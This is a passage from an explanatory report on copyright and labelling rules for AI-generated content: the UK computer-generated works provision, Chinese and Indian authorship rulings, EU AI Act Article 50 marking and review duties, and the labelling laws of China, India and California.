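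Repeal would leave sound recordings, films and broadcasts protected, because their protection doesn't depend on human creativity. A recording of birdsong has the same protection as a recording of a song. After repeal, a company that published an audiobook written and narrated by AI could still stop people from copying the recording, but probably not from typing out the words and selling them as a book.

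Repeal would also leave the waiting-list writer worse off. Today she probably owns her page whether it counts as AI-assisted or computer-generated, but after repeal she would own it only if it was AI-assisted. British courts would then have to decide how much human choice is enough, as the US Copyright Office already does. The government describes AI-assisted work as having creative expression that comes from a person, and gives the example of a text edited with help from an AI assistant. That example doesn't make clear what happens when the assistant rewrote most of the sentences.

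Section 9(3) remains law, because the government has only proposed repealing it and says it will keep monitoring its use. It isn't clear who would take the proposal forward. In October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture, wrote to a minister asking which department was now responsible for AI and copyright. None of the six questions in her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), mentions computer-generated works.

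### Chinese courts and the record of the prompts

China has no special rule for computer-generated works, so its courts have had to decide whether a person who uses an image generator is an ordinary author. In *Li v Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court decided that such a person can be. Li had used the generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman and posted it online. Liu used the image without permission to illustrate a poem. The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

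The judges regarded Li's decisions as his own intellectual contribution. He had chosen the model, written and ordered the prompts, set the technical parameters, and adjusted the prompts and settings until he was satisfied with the result. The UK government summarises the ruling as finding that Li had determined certain details through his prompts. The US Copyright Office would probably have treated the same prompts as instructions to an artist. The Beijing judges rejected that comparison because an artist has a will of her own and a model doesn't, so they saw Li as using a tool.

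By this argument the model can't be the author, but it doesn't follow that Li was. If a program produced pictures all night with nobody watching, its owner would also be the only candidate for authorship, but few people would call the owner an artist. The stronger part of the ruling is the evidence that the picture changed when Li changed the instructions.

Later cases turned on that evidence.

| Case | How the claimant made the image | Evidence of the process | Result |
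|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait, Beijing Internet Court, 2023 | Prompts and settings in Stable Diffusion | The prompts and settings, which could reproduce the picture | Protected |
| Half-heart on a waterfront, Changshu court, reported in 2025 | Prompts in Midjourney, then editing in Photoshop | The history in his Midjourney account | Protected |
| Butterfly-shaped chairs, Zhangjiagang court, 2025 | Prompts in Midjourney | No original record, and he could not recreate the pictures | Not protected |
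| Cat pendant, Beijing Internet Court, 2025 | Prompts, according to the claimant | A reconstruction made afterwards | Not protected |

In the pendant case, the court that had protected Li's portrait kept its earlier reasoning but ruled against the claimant. He said he had made creative choices, but he had kept no record of them, and the court would not accept a later simulation as proof of what he had done at the time. An image generator can produce a different picture each time, so a reconstruction may show only that somebody could have made a similar image.

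Requiring proof is reasonable, since nobody can tell from a finished picture whether its owner spent three hours on it or typed one line. But the requirement means that two people who did identical work can have different rights because one of them deleted a chat history. Better tools could make this worse, because a user who gets the picture he wants on the first attempt has fewer prompts and revisions to show a court than Li did, even if he had the whole composition in mind before he started. These rulings also come from individual courts and generally don't bind other Chinese judges.

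These claimants would have to prove much less under British law. To qualify under section 9(3), the owner of the pendant picture would need to show only that he had arranged for its creation, and an account record or an invoice might be enough. He would still face the originality problem.

### India applies a similar rule

India has a rule like Britain's, as do New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore. Section 2(d)(vi) of India's Copyright Act defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created". In August 2026 the Indian Copyright Office applied this wording to Stephen Thaler's *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, which the US Copyright Office had refused to register because it had no human author. Thaler's Indian application named his AI system DABUS as the author.

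As Thyagarajan reported in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*, Thaler argued that DABUS had generated the picture without a text prompt or any human intervention at the time. The registrar, Unnat Pandit, replied that "[a]utonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work". He reasoned that Thaler had caused the picture to be created by designing the system, choosing how to train it and supplying the photographs and text it learned from. He also accepted that the picture was original. He refused the application only because Thaler would not unconditionally correct the author's name, and left open remedies based on corrected details.

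The ruling helps people who build their own systems more than it helps other users. Most chatbot users did not design the system, train it or choose its data. If those are the acts that cause a work to be created, the author of a picture made with a commercial generator might be the company that built it. The registrar didn't have to choose between the builder and the user, because Thaler was both.

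In an earlier Indian case that favoured the user, the Copyright Office briefly registered an AI tool called RAGHAV as co-author of an artwork with its user, Ankit Sahni, and then withdrew the tool's status, according to Mishra (2026) in *Who owns the machine's imagination?*. Mishra concludes that Indian law protects AI-assisted work only if a person contributed enough skill and judgment, and doubts that a prompt like "draw a landscape" would qualify. The August ruling found originality in a picture made without any prompt, which is hard to reconcile with Mishra's conclusion unless building the system counts as the skill. Sahni is now one of Thaler's lawyers in his appeal. The Delhi High Court asked the registrar to respond on 26 November 2026 and will hear the case again in March 2027, according to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*.

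### Thirty-eight years on the statute book

The British definition has lasted partly because it names no technology and doesn't require anyone to measure how much of a work came from a machine. It should also work for AI agents, since somebody normally sets up the agent and gives it a task, even if that person does little afterwards.

But section 9(3) has lasted mainly because almost nobody has used it. Britain has no copyright register, so no official has to decide whether a work is computer-generated. Owners also have little reason to raise the question, because anyone who can plausibly claim to be the human author gets a longer copyright, moral rights and a much safer legal position. Section 9(3) is useful only to someone who sues over a work while admitting that no person created it, and that has been rare.

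The British rule has survived since 1988, but that is weak evidence that judges could apply it to an ordinary AI picture. A single contested case could have forced a court to settle the conflict at the rule's centre, which remains unresolved. The US Copyright Office's guidance dates only from 2023, but the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025, and the weak points of its approach are far better known. In the Delhi appeal, a senior court may give its view on similar wording before any British judge has to.

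## The European Union's labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU AI Act will get much more use than Britain's definition of computer-generated work, which has lasted partly because few people have had a reason to use it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has applied to companies that offer text, image, sound or video generators in the EU, and to organisations that use such tools to publish certain kinds of content. Its purpose is to reduce deception, so it governs what people can find out about the origin of content.

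### Who has to do what, and when

Article 50 contains four duties. Two have little to do with authorship: people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and when a system is inferring their emotions or sorting them by biometric data. Of the other two, the marking duty requires providers to ensure that output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The labelling duty requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a deepfake, or a text that they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest.

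The Act covers content that is "generated or manipulated", so the same duty applies to a picture made entirely by AI and a photograph that AI altered. It therefore has no category for AI-assisted work.

The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50, in the *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), treat whoever decides how to use the AI as the deployer, so a newspaper is a deployer but its reporters are not. If a company hires an advertising agency and leaves the use of AI to the agency, only the agency is a deployer. Platforms that only host other people's content aren't deployers, and private individuals generally aren't either. But Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, noted that under the draft guidelines an individual who publicly spreads a deepfake on a matter of public interest might still have to label it.

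The Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. The term covers a listed company's report to investors, but not a fantasy novel or advice that a consultant writes for one client.

The duties start on different dates.

| Date | What starts |
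|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Labelling by all deployers, and marking by providers of systems new to the market |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Under the code of practice, watermark detectors from different providers must work together |

An amendment to the Act introduced the later date for older systems, which applies only to marking. Nobody has to mark or label pictures made before August. For text, the publication date matters, so an article that a chatbot wrote in July needs a label if a newspaper publishes it in September without proper review.

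The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and lower for a small or medium-sized one. A publisher with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of up to €60,000, and a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million.

### The distinction the drafters dropped

The Commission appointed six independent experts to write a voluntary code of practice that shows companies how to comply with the marking and labelling duties. The experts first tried to add the category that the Act lacks. Their December 2025 draft required deployers to classify their deepfakes and published text as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Freshfields. A common EU icon would have shown readers the classification.

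The second draft, in March 2026, dropped this classification, and the final code of 10 June did not bring it back. The European Commission's general description of the code suggests why. Its web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* presents the code as a way to meet the Act's requirements without adding new ones. A compulsory distinction would have added one, since the same duty applies to generated and manipulated content. With the distinction in place, a publisher could also have told its readers plainly that it had used AI and still broken the code by picking the wrong category.

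The March 2026 commentary with the power-line example raised a more practical objection, that there are no criteria for telling assisted work from generated work. Critics could reasonably want the distinction and still doubt that a publisher could apply it. However, a single label for both cases leaves readers unable to tell how much the AI did.

The icons partly preserve the distinction. Deployers can use one icon for work made wholly by AI, another for work that AI altered, or a basic icon that opens a second layer of explanation. All three are optional, and deployers can use their own equivalent label. Freshfields reported that in tests in several member states, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice. This supports putting a word on the icon, though it doesn't show that publishers will choose the right one.

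"Modified" is also easier to apply than "assisted", because it depends on whether something existed before the AI worked on it. A photograph with an altered background is clearly modified. Text is harder to classify. The page about hospital waiting lists was a person's draft before a chatbot rewrote it, so "modified" fits, even though the chatbot composed most of the sentences. If the chatbot had written the draft and the writer had then replaced half of it, neither "modified" nor "fully AI-generated" would fit, because the AI would have modified nothing and half the text would be the writer's. The basic icon would then be the honest choice, if the writer used the second layer to explain what happened.

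### What counts as editing

Because the rules have no category for assisted work, the important line is between AI content and ordinary editing. The marking duty exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" and systems that do not substantially alter the material a user gives them, or its meaning.

The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example by correcting grammar or adjusting the layout, without generating anything new. Editing is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The test for a substantial alteration uses nearly the same factors and requires case-by-case judgment, and the Commission's examples are more useful than either definition.

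| What the AI does | Does the output need a mark? |
|---|---|
| Corrects grammar or lightly polishes the style of a text | No |
| Translates an article | No |
| Transcribes a conversation | No |
| Turns a black-and-white photograph into a colour one | No |
| Fills in extra picture at the edges to fit a different screen shape | No |
| Summarises an article | Yes |
| Rewrites a text so that its style, structure and meaning change | Yes |
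| Removes a person from a photograph in a way that changes its meaning | Yes |
| Alters someone's body shape or skin colour | Yes |

The Commission's test measures how far the result departs from the original, regardless of how much of it the AI composed. An AI translation needs no mark, even though no person wrote any of its sentences, because a faithful translation keeps the original's meaning. A summary may need one even if it reuses many of the author's own sentences, because it leaves things out and so changes the emphasis. This is a coherent position for a law against deception. The US Copyright Office is concerned with who wrote the words, so it excludes the same translation from a copyright claim, and Amazon counts it as AI-generated.

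The guidelines are less coherent on pictures. Colourising software has to guess colours that the original never recorded. In a photograph of a political march in the 1920s, its guess about the flags could change which party a viewer thinks is marching. The guidelines require a mark for altering a person's skin colour, yet a colouriser has to invent skin colour for everyone in the picture. Filling in the edges of an image also creates scenery that the camera did not record. The general test could still require a mark on a misleading result, since the exemption is for minor changes, but a company reading the list would probably conclude that its colourising tool needs no marks at all.

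Article 50 treats a translation differently once somebody publishes it. The exception for standard editing applies to the marking duty but not to the labelling duty for text. The Commission lists an AI-supported translation of a human-written article as an example of text that needs no label because a person reviewed it. This implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest does need a label, although the company whose system produced it had no duty to mark it. A newspaper that translated its health coverage with an AI tool and published the result unchecked and unlabelled would break the law, and an inspector might not find a watermark in the text.

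The same gap affects light corrections. A deployer could argue, probably correctly, that AI hasn't "manipulated" an article if it only fixed the commas, but the guidelines settle this point only for marking.

Providers have a different problem, because a chatbot may correct one user's spelling and write a speech for the next, and the duty to mark applies only to the speech. The provider must either classify every reply or mark them all. Marking them all is simpler, and, as Cable noted, Anthropic's watermark extends to some exempt categories. But the Commission also requires marking systems to distinguish AI content accurately from other content. If a detector flags a student's own essay because a chatbot corrected its punctuation, the watermark is really there, but the student's teacher may wrongly conclude that AI wrote the essay.

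### Mixed content and source code

Content can need a mark even if only part of it comes from AI. The Commission counts material that mixes human and AI work as synthetic if the AI's part goes beyond standard editing, and it sets no minimum share. The labelling rule also covers partial AI use. For example, a lifestyle website's article comparing how diets affect a disease needs a label if AI manipulated only some parts of it, unless somebody reviews the article.

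This avoids the argument over "substantially" that divided McClatchy and its journalists, since nobody has to calculate a percentage. It also means that readers can't tell from a label whether AI wrote one paragraph or twenty.

The first draft of the code of practice, published by the European Commission (2025) in December 2025, still included a request for technical advice on how to mark AI-generated software. The guidelines then excluded software code from the duty, along with any ordinary-language comments that form an integral part of it. The Commission reasons that the rule protects people from deception, while software code is for computers to run. Programmers also read code, and some open-source projects ask contributors to declare AI use. Those projects are concerned with quality and responsibility, which Article 50 was not written to address.

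The exclusion is awkward to apply when code contains text for the public. An AI agent building a charity's website may write the page layout and the charity's description of a disease in the same file. The layout is source code, but visitors will read the description, so the purpose of the rule suggests that it should carry a mark. The Commission excludes markup languages, in which web pages are written, without explaining how to treat the words inside them.

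### The 200-token limit

The only number in the EU's definition comes from the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which generally requires two layers of marking for pictures, sound, video and text in files that can carry extra data. The first layer is metadata, a digitally signed record attached to the file. The second is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which is harder to separate from the content than metadata is.

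Plain text that a user copies out of a chat window can't carry metadata, so the watermark is its only mark. Signatories must watermark such text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. A token is a piece of text that a model processes, often a word or part of one. The December draft had already noted that marking very short texts would reduce their quality.

The limit makes technical sense because a watermark needs enough text to be detectable. Its legal status is less clear. The guidelines exempt outputs such as single words, captions and button labels. A 100-word paragraph is too long for that exemption and falls under Article 50, but the code does not call for marking it. The two documents are consistent only because the Act requires marking as far as technically feasible.

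The effect of the limit depends on how people work. If a communications officer asks a chatbot for a 1,200-word article in one request, the reply is long enough for a watermark. If she asks for it as ten separate paragraphs of 120 words, each reply is about 160 tokens, and the article could have no watermark if the limit applies to each reply. She may not be trying to avoid detection, since many people write with AI a paragraph at a time. Word processors that suggest a phrase or a sentence will stay below the limit even when a writer accepts hundreds of suggestions.

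The limit therefore covers an agent that writes a whole report but not an assistant that helps with every line. This roughly matches the ordinary distinction between generated and assisted work, which the drafters had removed from the labels. The match is accidental, though, because 120 words written entirely by AI are still below the limit.

The public won't always be able to check longer text easily either. To compensate for weaker watermarks in free-form text, the code lets providers restrict the relevant detector to verified expert users. A fact-checker may therefore be able to find out whether a 300-word statement came from a chatbot when an ordinary reader can't.

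### Deepfakes of people who don't exist

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated images, sound or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anyone or anything that could plausibly exist, although the word would ordinarily exclude an invented person. A realistic video of an invented woman can therefore be a deepfake, but a video of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't.

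This reading matters most in advertising. If a company used an invented model such as Tilly Norwood to demonstrate a shampoo, the advertisement would almost certainly need a label in the EU, as it would in New York. The European rule also covers cloned celebrities, which New York's disclosure law does not. The Commission treats an AI picture of a product, such as the shampoo bottle, as a deepfake if it misleads people about how the product looks, for example by making it more appealing than the real one. A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is fine as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car.

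Small edits do not turn a photograph into a deepfake. The Commission's examples include colour correction and removing a passer-by from the background, though it expects more caution with news photographs. The marking duty can treat the same edit differently, because removing a person requires a mark if it changes the meaning of the picture.

In a film, an AI-generated background behind real actors is unlikely to count as a deepfake, but a fully AI-generated actor, a replica of a dead one or a living actor made to look younger probably does. The US Copyright Office classed making an actor look younger as assistive use, but its test is who made the creative choices, whereas the EU's is what the audience will believe. Because a film is evidently fiction, its makers may disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing. Garina pointed out that there was no detailed guidance on how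 to do this.

The ordinary label applies to an advertisement that uses a realistic invented person to sell a product. The Commission also gives priority to information when a work both informs and entertains, so documentary makers can't rely on a film's artistic ambitions to get the lighter rule.

The review exemption applies only to text, so a deepfake needs a label even after an editor has checked it. For example, an AI reconstruction of a flood needs a label if viewers could take it for real footage, even if it matches the evidence.

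### What review has to include

Text on a matter of public interest does not need a label if it meets two conditions. Someone must have reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission defines human review as people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment deliberately examining a text's substance, and it requires at least fact-checking. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Existing professional standards can serve as evidence of either. The name or function of whoever is responsible, with contact details, should be easy to find.

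Several common practices are not enough:

- checking only spelling or grammar
- having an editorial policy that nobody applies to the text
- letting another AI system do the review
- giving quick approval without engaging with the substance

In one of the Commission's examples, a website publishes AI articles that a second AI system has edited and a person has checked only for grammar. The articles need labels, as does a self-published AI book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed.

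The writer with the page on hospital waiting lists would probably need no label. Her subject is public health, and the chatbot's rewrite was substantial enough to count, but she corrected a figure and reworked the ending. To avoid the label, she would also have to check the other facts, know the subject well enough to do so, and take legal responsibility for the book. The Commission's definition does not require a separate reviewer, so a knowledgeable author can review her own chatbot's work. This is convenient for self-publishers, though people are often poor at finding mistakes in text they asked for and liked.

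The exemption also depends on when AI is used. If someone uses AI to modify, supplement or reformulate a text after the editor has signed it off, the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated or manipulated. A substantive change cancels the exemption, because the editor accepted responsibility for a different version from the one readers get. Correcting a typing error with AI after sign-off should make no difference.

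If a European publisher adopted a tool like McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent, which rewrites stories for different audiences, an editor's approval of the original story would not cover the rewrite. The publisher would need to review the new version or label it. The same applies to a website that has AI shorten approved articles for phone screens. If a news service used AI to write a different version for every reader, editors could not review them all, and labelling would be the only practical way to comply. This part of the rule holds up well as tools improve because it applies however good the rewrite is.

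### One editor and 300 articles

As with review clauses in newsroom contracts, a publisher can claim much more review than its editors have time to do. An editor who approves 300 AI articles in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Nobody can check the facts of a news story in that time, so the articles need labels under the Commission's definition. If a proper check takes fifteen minutes, an editor can review 32 articles a day, and the publisher needs nine or ten editors to handle 300.

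The definition is therefore stricter than the typical newsroom clause, but a breach would be hard to prove. The code requires signatories to identify who holds editorial responsibility and to document the organisational measures that ensure adequate review, but according to Freshfields, they expressly don't have to record individual reviews. An authority investigating the 300 articles would find a named editor, a written procedure and an approval for each article, but no record of how long she spent or what she looked at.

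It could still compare the number of articles with the number of editors and their working hours, which a publisher can't easily hide. A false claim that any fact-check would have caught is also good evidence that nobody checked. But such claims become rarer as models make fewer mistakes, and the safeguard would then depend almost entirely on staffing figures.

The rules could be improved simply by making publishers keep a brief record of each review, such as the reviewer's name, the time spent and the facts checked. Large newsrooms already hold much of this information in their editing systems, but collecting it would burden small publishers. Editors who approve articles carelessly could fill in the records just as carelessly, but an inspector could at least check those records for false entries.

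The exemption also means that, in practice, the label marks text that no responsible person has properly examined. Text written entirely by AI can appear without a label after review, while a mostly human article with a few AI paragraphs needs one if nobody checked it. This may be more useful than a warning that AI wrote the text, but readers who assume an unlabelled article was written by a person will sometimes be wrong. Publishers also have a strong incentive to claim that a review took place, because a label makes their journalism look unchecked.

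### From approval to enforcement

When companies had to start complying with Article 50 on 2 August, the Commission had published its guidelines interpreting the article but had not formally adopted them. It had approved their content on 20 July only as a draft, because the translations weren't ready. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that formal adoption would follow once all language versions were available, and that the guidelines would apply only from then.

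The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a page last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. It mentions no changes to the July text. Even after adoption, the guidelines aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a final interpretation, and the Commission expects to revise the guidelines as cases and technology develop.

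Companies can sign the provider and deployer sections of the code separately. By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed, and by September the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had confirmed that the code was adequate, according to the European Commission. Authorities will focus on whether a signatory has followed the code, while a company that hasn't signed must show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information. Signing doesn't prove compliance, though, and the number of signatories is weak evidence of how many publishers label their text correctly.

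The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* divides enforcement between national market surveillance authorities, the EU's AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which deals with EU institutions. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they run on, so it would usually deal with a chatbot maker that failed to mark its output. A national authority would normally deal with a newspaper that failed to label an article. Because 27 member states apply words such as "cursory" and "substantially", the results could easily differ between countries.

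The Commission's pages on the code and the guidelines mention no fines or formal cases under Article 50 so far. That isn't surprising, since older systems have had to mark their output only since 2 December, and national authorities may be investigating without announcing it. Garina expected much to depend on how these authorities interpret the rules, because the line between a deepfake and ordinary editing still has to be drawn case by case. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them, including a rival publisher or a reporter whose story was reworded after approval.

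## Labelling laws in China, India and California

China had enforced its labelling law for eleven months when the EU's Article 50 took effect. India's rules started in February 2026, and California's law began on the same day as Article 50. Like the EU, all three had to decide when an edited picture counts as an AI picture, and each chose a different test.

Removing something from a photograph with AI shows the difference. Suppose a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a litter bin from a picture of a street, and the tool fills the gap with generated pavement. She then removes a police officer from a picture of a demonstration in the same way. Only the second edit changes what viewers believe happened.

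### China: confirmed, possible and suspected

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Article 3 covers text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes and other information "generated or synthesized using AI technology", in the translation from AGORA's archive of AI laws (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025). It sets no minimum share of AI work and doesn't require the content to be deceptive.

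China requires companies that offer AI tools to add two kinds of label. People can see or hear the explicit label, such as a notice on a picture, at the start of a video or beside a text. The implicit label is in the file's metadata and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Zhipu AI's chatbot Qingyan now displays an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to any text a user copies.

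The visible label isn't always compulsory. An older regulation on "deep synthesis", the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), requires it where a service could confuse or mislead the public, for example by swapping faces, imitating voices or significantly altering content. The hidden label applies more widely, to content that a service generated or edited. The photographer's tool should therefore put a hidden label in both pictures. The picture missing the police officer probably needs a visible label too, but the one missing the bin probably doesn't.

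But once she posts the pictures, Article 6 requires the platform to check each file and attach a notice that depends on the evidence it finds.

| What the platform finds | What its notice tells users |
|---|---|
| A hidden label that identifies the file as AI content | This is AI content |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI content | This may be AI content |
| No hidden label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | This is suspected AI content |

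Most labelling rules force a platform to give a yes-or-no answer, even if it has only a detector's guess. The Chinese system lets the platform label such content "suspected" instead. This is an improvement, because wrongly calling a genuine video "suspected" is a smaller mistake than calling it fake.

But the grades measure the strength of the evidence, not how much of the work AI did. The platform must present the street picture as AI content because it has a hidden label, although a camera recorded nearly all of it. If someone generates an entire video and strips its metadata, the platform can mark it as "suspected" at most, and it gets no notice if the platform finds no traces of AI. The grades allow for degrees of proof, but Article 3 still defines content as either AI-generated or not.

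The middle grade is hedged even though users who admit to using AI are usually right. The hedge makes sense if people sometimes claim that genuine material is AI-generated, as a politician's aide might do with an embarrassing recording. The platform must also write its finding into the metadata, so the finding stays with the file when it moves to another site.

Better tools will cause problems at both ends of the scale. As generators improve, traces of AI become harder to detect, so fewer files will be graded "suspected". Meanwhile, photo apps are adding AI editing, so more ordinary pictures will carry a hidden label and count as confirmed.

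Users can also ask for a file without a visible label. The provider may agree if its terms explain that the user must now do the labelling, and it must keep a log for at least six months. An investigator could use the log to trace an unlabelled video to the person who requested it, though the log might no longer exist a year later. Anyone who posts AI content has to declare it, even if the content is protected by copyright, as the portrait in *Li v Liu* was. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal a label.

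The rules set no fines. Regulators for the internet, telecommunications, policing and broadcasting apply penalties from other laws. Caixin Global reported that the government ran a three-month campaign against AI misuse from April 2025, and that the social platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu were among the companies that took steps to comply with the labelling rules. The campaign began before the labelling duty existed, so it is evidence that Chinese regulators act against AI content, but not of how strictly they enforce labels.

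### India: what a viewer would believe

India amended its rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026 and gave companies ten days to comply. The amendment regulates "synthetically generated information". The definition, quoted in full in Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), covers sound and pictures that someone created or altered "using a computer resource" so that they appear real, and that show a person or event in a way viewers are likely to perceive as "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

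The Indian definition doesn't depend on AI. If the photographer removes the police officer by hand in ordinary editing software, the result is as synthetic as if a model had done it. This makes the definition unusually resistant to changes in technology, because nobody has to decide whether a photo editor with one AI feature is an AI tool. According to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, the definition excludes text, so an AI-written news article needs no label.

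An exemption covers routine editing in good faith, such as formatting, colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription and compression. According to Mondaq, the edit must not "materially alter, distort, or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning" of the original. Ordinary documents, teaching materials and changes that improve accessibility are also exempt. In its list of frequently asked questions, quoted by ThePrint, the ministry writes, "Not every AI-assisted creation or editing qualifies".

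The street picture therefore needs no label in India, as long as the missing bin doesn't matter to anyone. The demonstration picture needs one because removing the officer changes the meaning of the scene. This matches what most people would want from a law against deception. If the street picture were evidence in a dispute about rubbish collection, removing the bin would matter, and the exemption would no longer apply.

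The duty to label falls first on companies that provide the tools. They must label synthetic content prominently and embed permanent metadata or another identifier where feasible. A tool that erases objects receives only a picture and a marked area, so its provider cannot reliably tell whether the picture will appear in a family album or a court file, or whether the user is acting in good faith. A cautious company would label every removal, even exempt ones, while a careless one would label none.

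Platforms that host the pictures must also proactively detect, block and label synthetic content, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. A platform that fails can lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post. Platforms also have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, warned that such deadlines leave little time for human judgment and could lead platforms to remove parody and political commentary. Platforms especially need that time when a definition depends on what the content means.

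The October 2025 draft was simpler and stricter, and would have required a visible label to cover at least 10% of the picture. On a phone video of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, that is a full-width band 192 pixels high. Because the draft's definition was also broad, a picture with one small correction could have needed a label covering a tenth of it. The commentary *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* called the draft "extraordinarily overbroad" and welcomed the exemptions the ministry added later.

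The final rules drop the 10% requirement and only require the label to be "prominent". This is harder to enforce, because an inspector can measure 10% but prominence is open to dispute. The change was still right, since a label that takes up 10% of a short clip, a poster or a thumbnail affects the viewer very differently in each case.

Companies that are unsure what counts as routine editing mostly rely on answers from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), but the ministry's *IT Act & Rules* describes these as "not a legal document". In August 2026, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* reported that the ministry might legally require platforms to follow its clarifications, advisories and guidelines. Officials could then change where editing ends and synthesis begins without amending the definition.

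### California: a list of techniques

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and later moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026. SB 1000, which rewrote much of the Act, came into force eight weeks after that, on 30 September.

The original Act covered only companies whose generative AI systems had more than one million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) removed that threshold, so the Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in any image, video or audio that their system "created or altered, except by minor modification". The disclosure must name the provider and the system, give the date and time, and indicate whether the system created or altered the content. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads these disclosures.

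"Minor modification" covers only eight kinds of edit: sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, converting the file format, removing noise, and changing brightness, contrast or colour. Removing an object isn't one of them, so both of the photographer's pictures need a hidden disclosure that AI altered them, but not a visible label.

A toolmaker can apply this list automatically, without guessing what an edit means. But the list doesn't separate edits that change an image's meaning from those that don't. Cropping the police officer out of the frame is minor, even though it may have the same effect on viewers as erasing him. Changing someone's skin colour is a "change to color", so on a literal reading it needs no disclosure, although the European Commission's guidelines require a mark for it.

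The list will also become outdated as tools change. Sharpening, which is on the list, used to mean increasing the contrast along edges that the camera had recorded, but a generative model can "sharpen" a blurred face by inventing eyes and a mouth. *SB 1000* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, reports that the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a campaign group, asked legislators to refine the list.

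The Act's largest omission is text. Its definition of a generative AI system includes systems that write, but the disclosure duty covers only pictures, video and sound. According to the committee's analysis, this is partly because standards for watermarking images and video have progressed, while it is "far less clear" how to watermark text. The page about hospital waiting lists would not have to be marked in California or India. In China, the chatbot's provider would have to label it, and the writer would have to declare it if she posted it on a platform.

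SB 1000 also dropped a requirement that providers offer users a visible label. Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels make everything without one seem authentic. The campaign group replied that they are the easiest way for a consumer to find out where a picture came from. Both are right, but the disclosure that remains is hidden from ordinary viewers, like the EU's marks.

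The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. California's attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. At one violation a day, a year of non-compliance would cost $1,825,000. A large AI company could easily pay that, but it could ruin a student who puts a small image generator online, and the Act has covered such students since September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists one major exemption, which lasts until 2029 and covers systems that mainly serve as assistive technology for disabled people. The exemption followed objections that a label on an artificial voice would misrepresent a person's own words as synthetic. A provider that falsely claims it risks a penalty of $50,000 a day.

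*California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported gaps in compliance about two weeks after the law took effect.

### Maker, tool or platform

The results for the photographer's pictures depend largely on whom each law asks to make the decision.

| Edit | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI removes the litter bin | Hidden label, and a notice once she posts it | No label | Hidden label only |
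| AI removes the police officer | Hidden label, probably a visible one, and a notice once she posts it | Visible label and an identifier | Hidden label only |
| She crops the officer out by hand | No label | Arguable, since cropping is routine but changes the context | No label |

Only the toolmaker knows for certain that AI changed the picture. It doesn't know why, so a duty that depends only on whether AI made a change, as in California, suits it much better than one that depends on good faith. The photographer knows exactly what she removed and why, but has the most to gain from not disclosing it. A platform usually has only the file and whatever she tells it.

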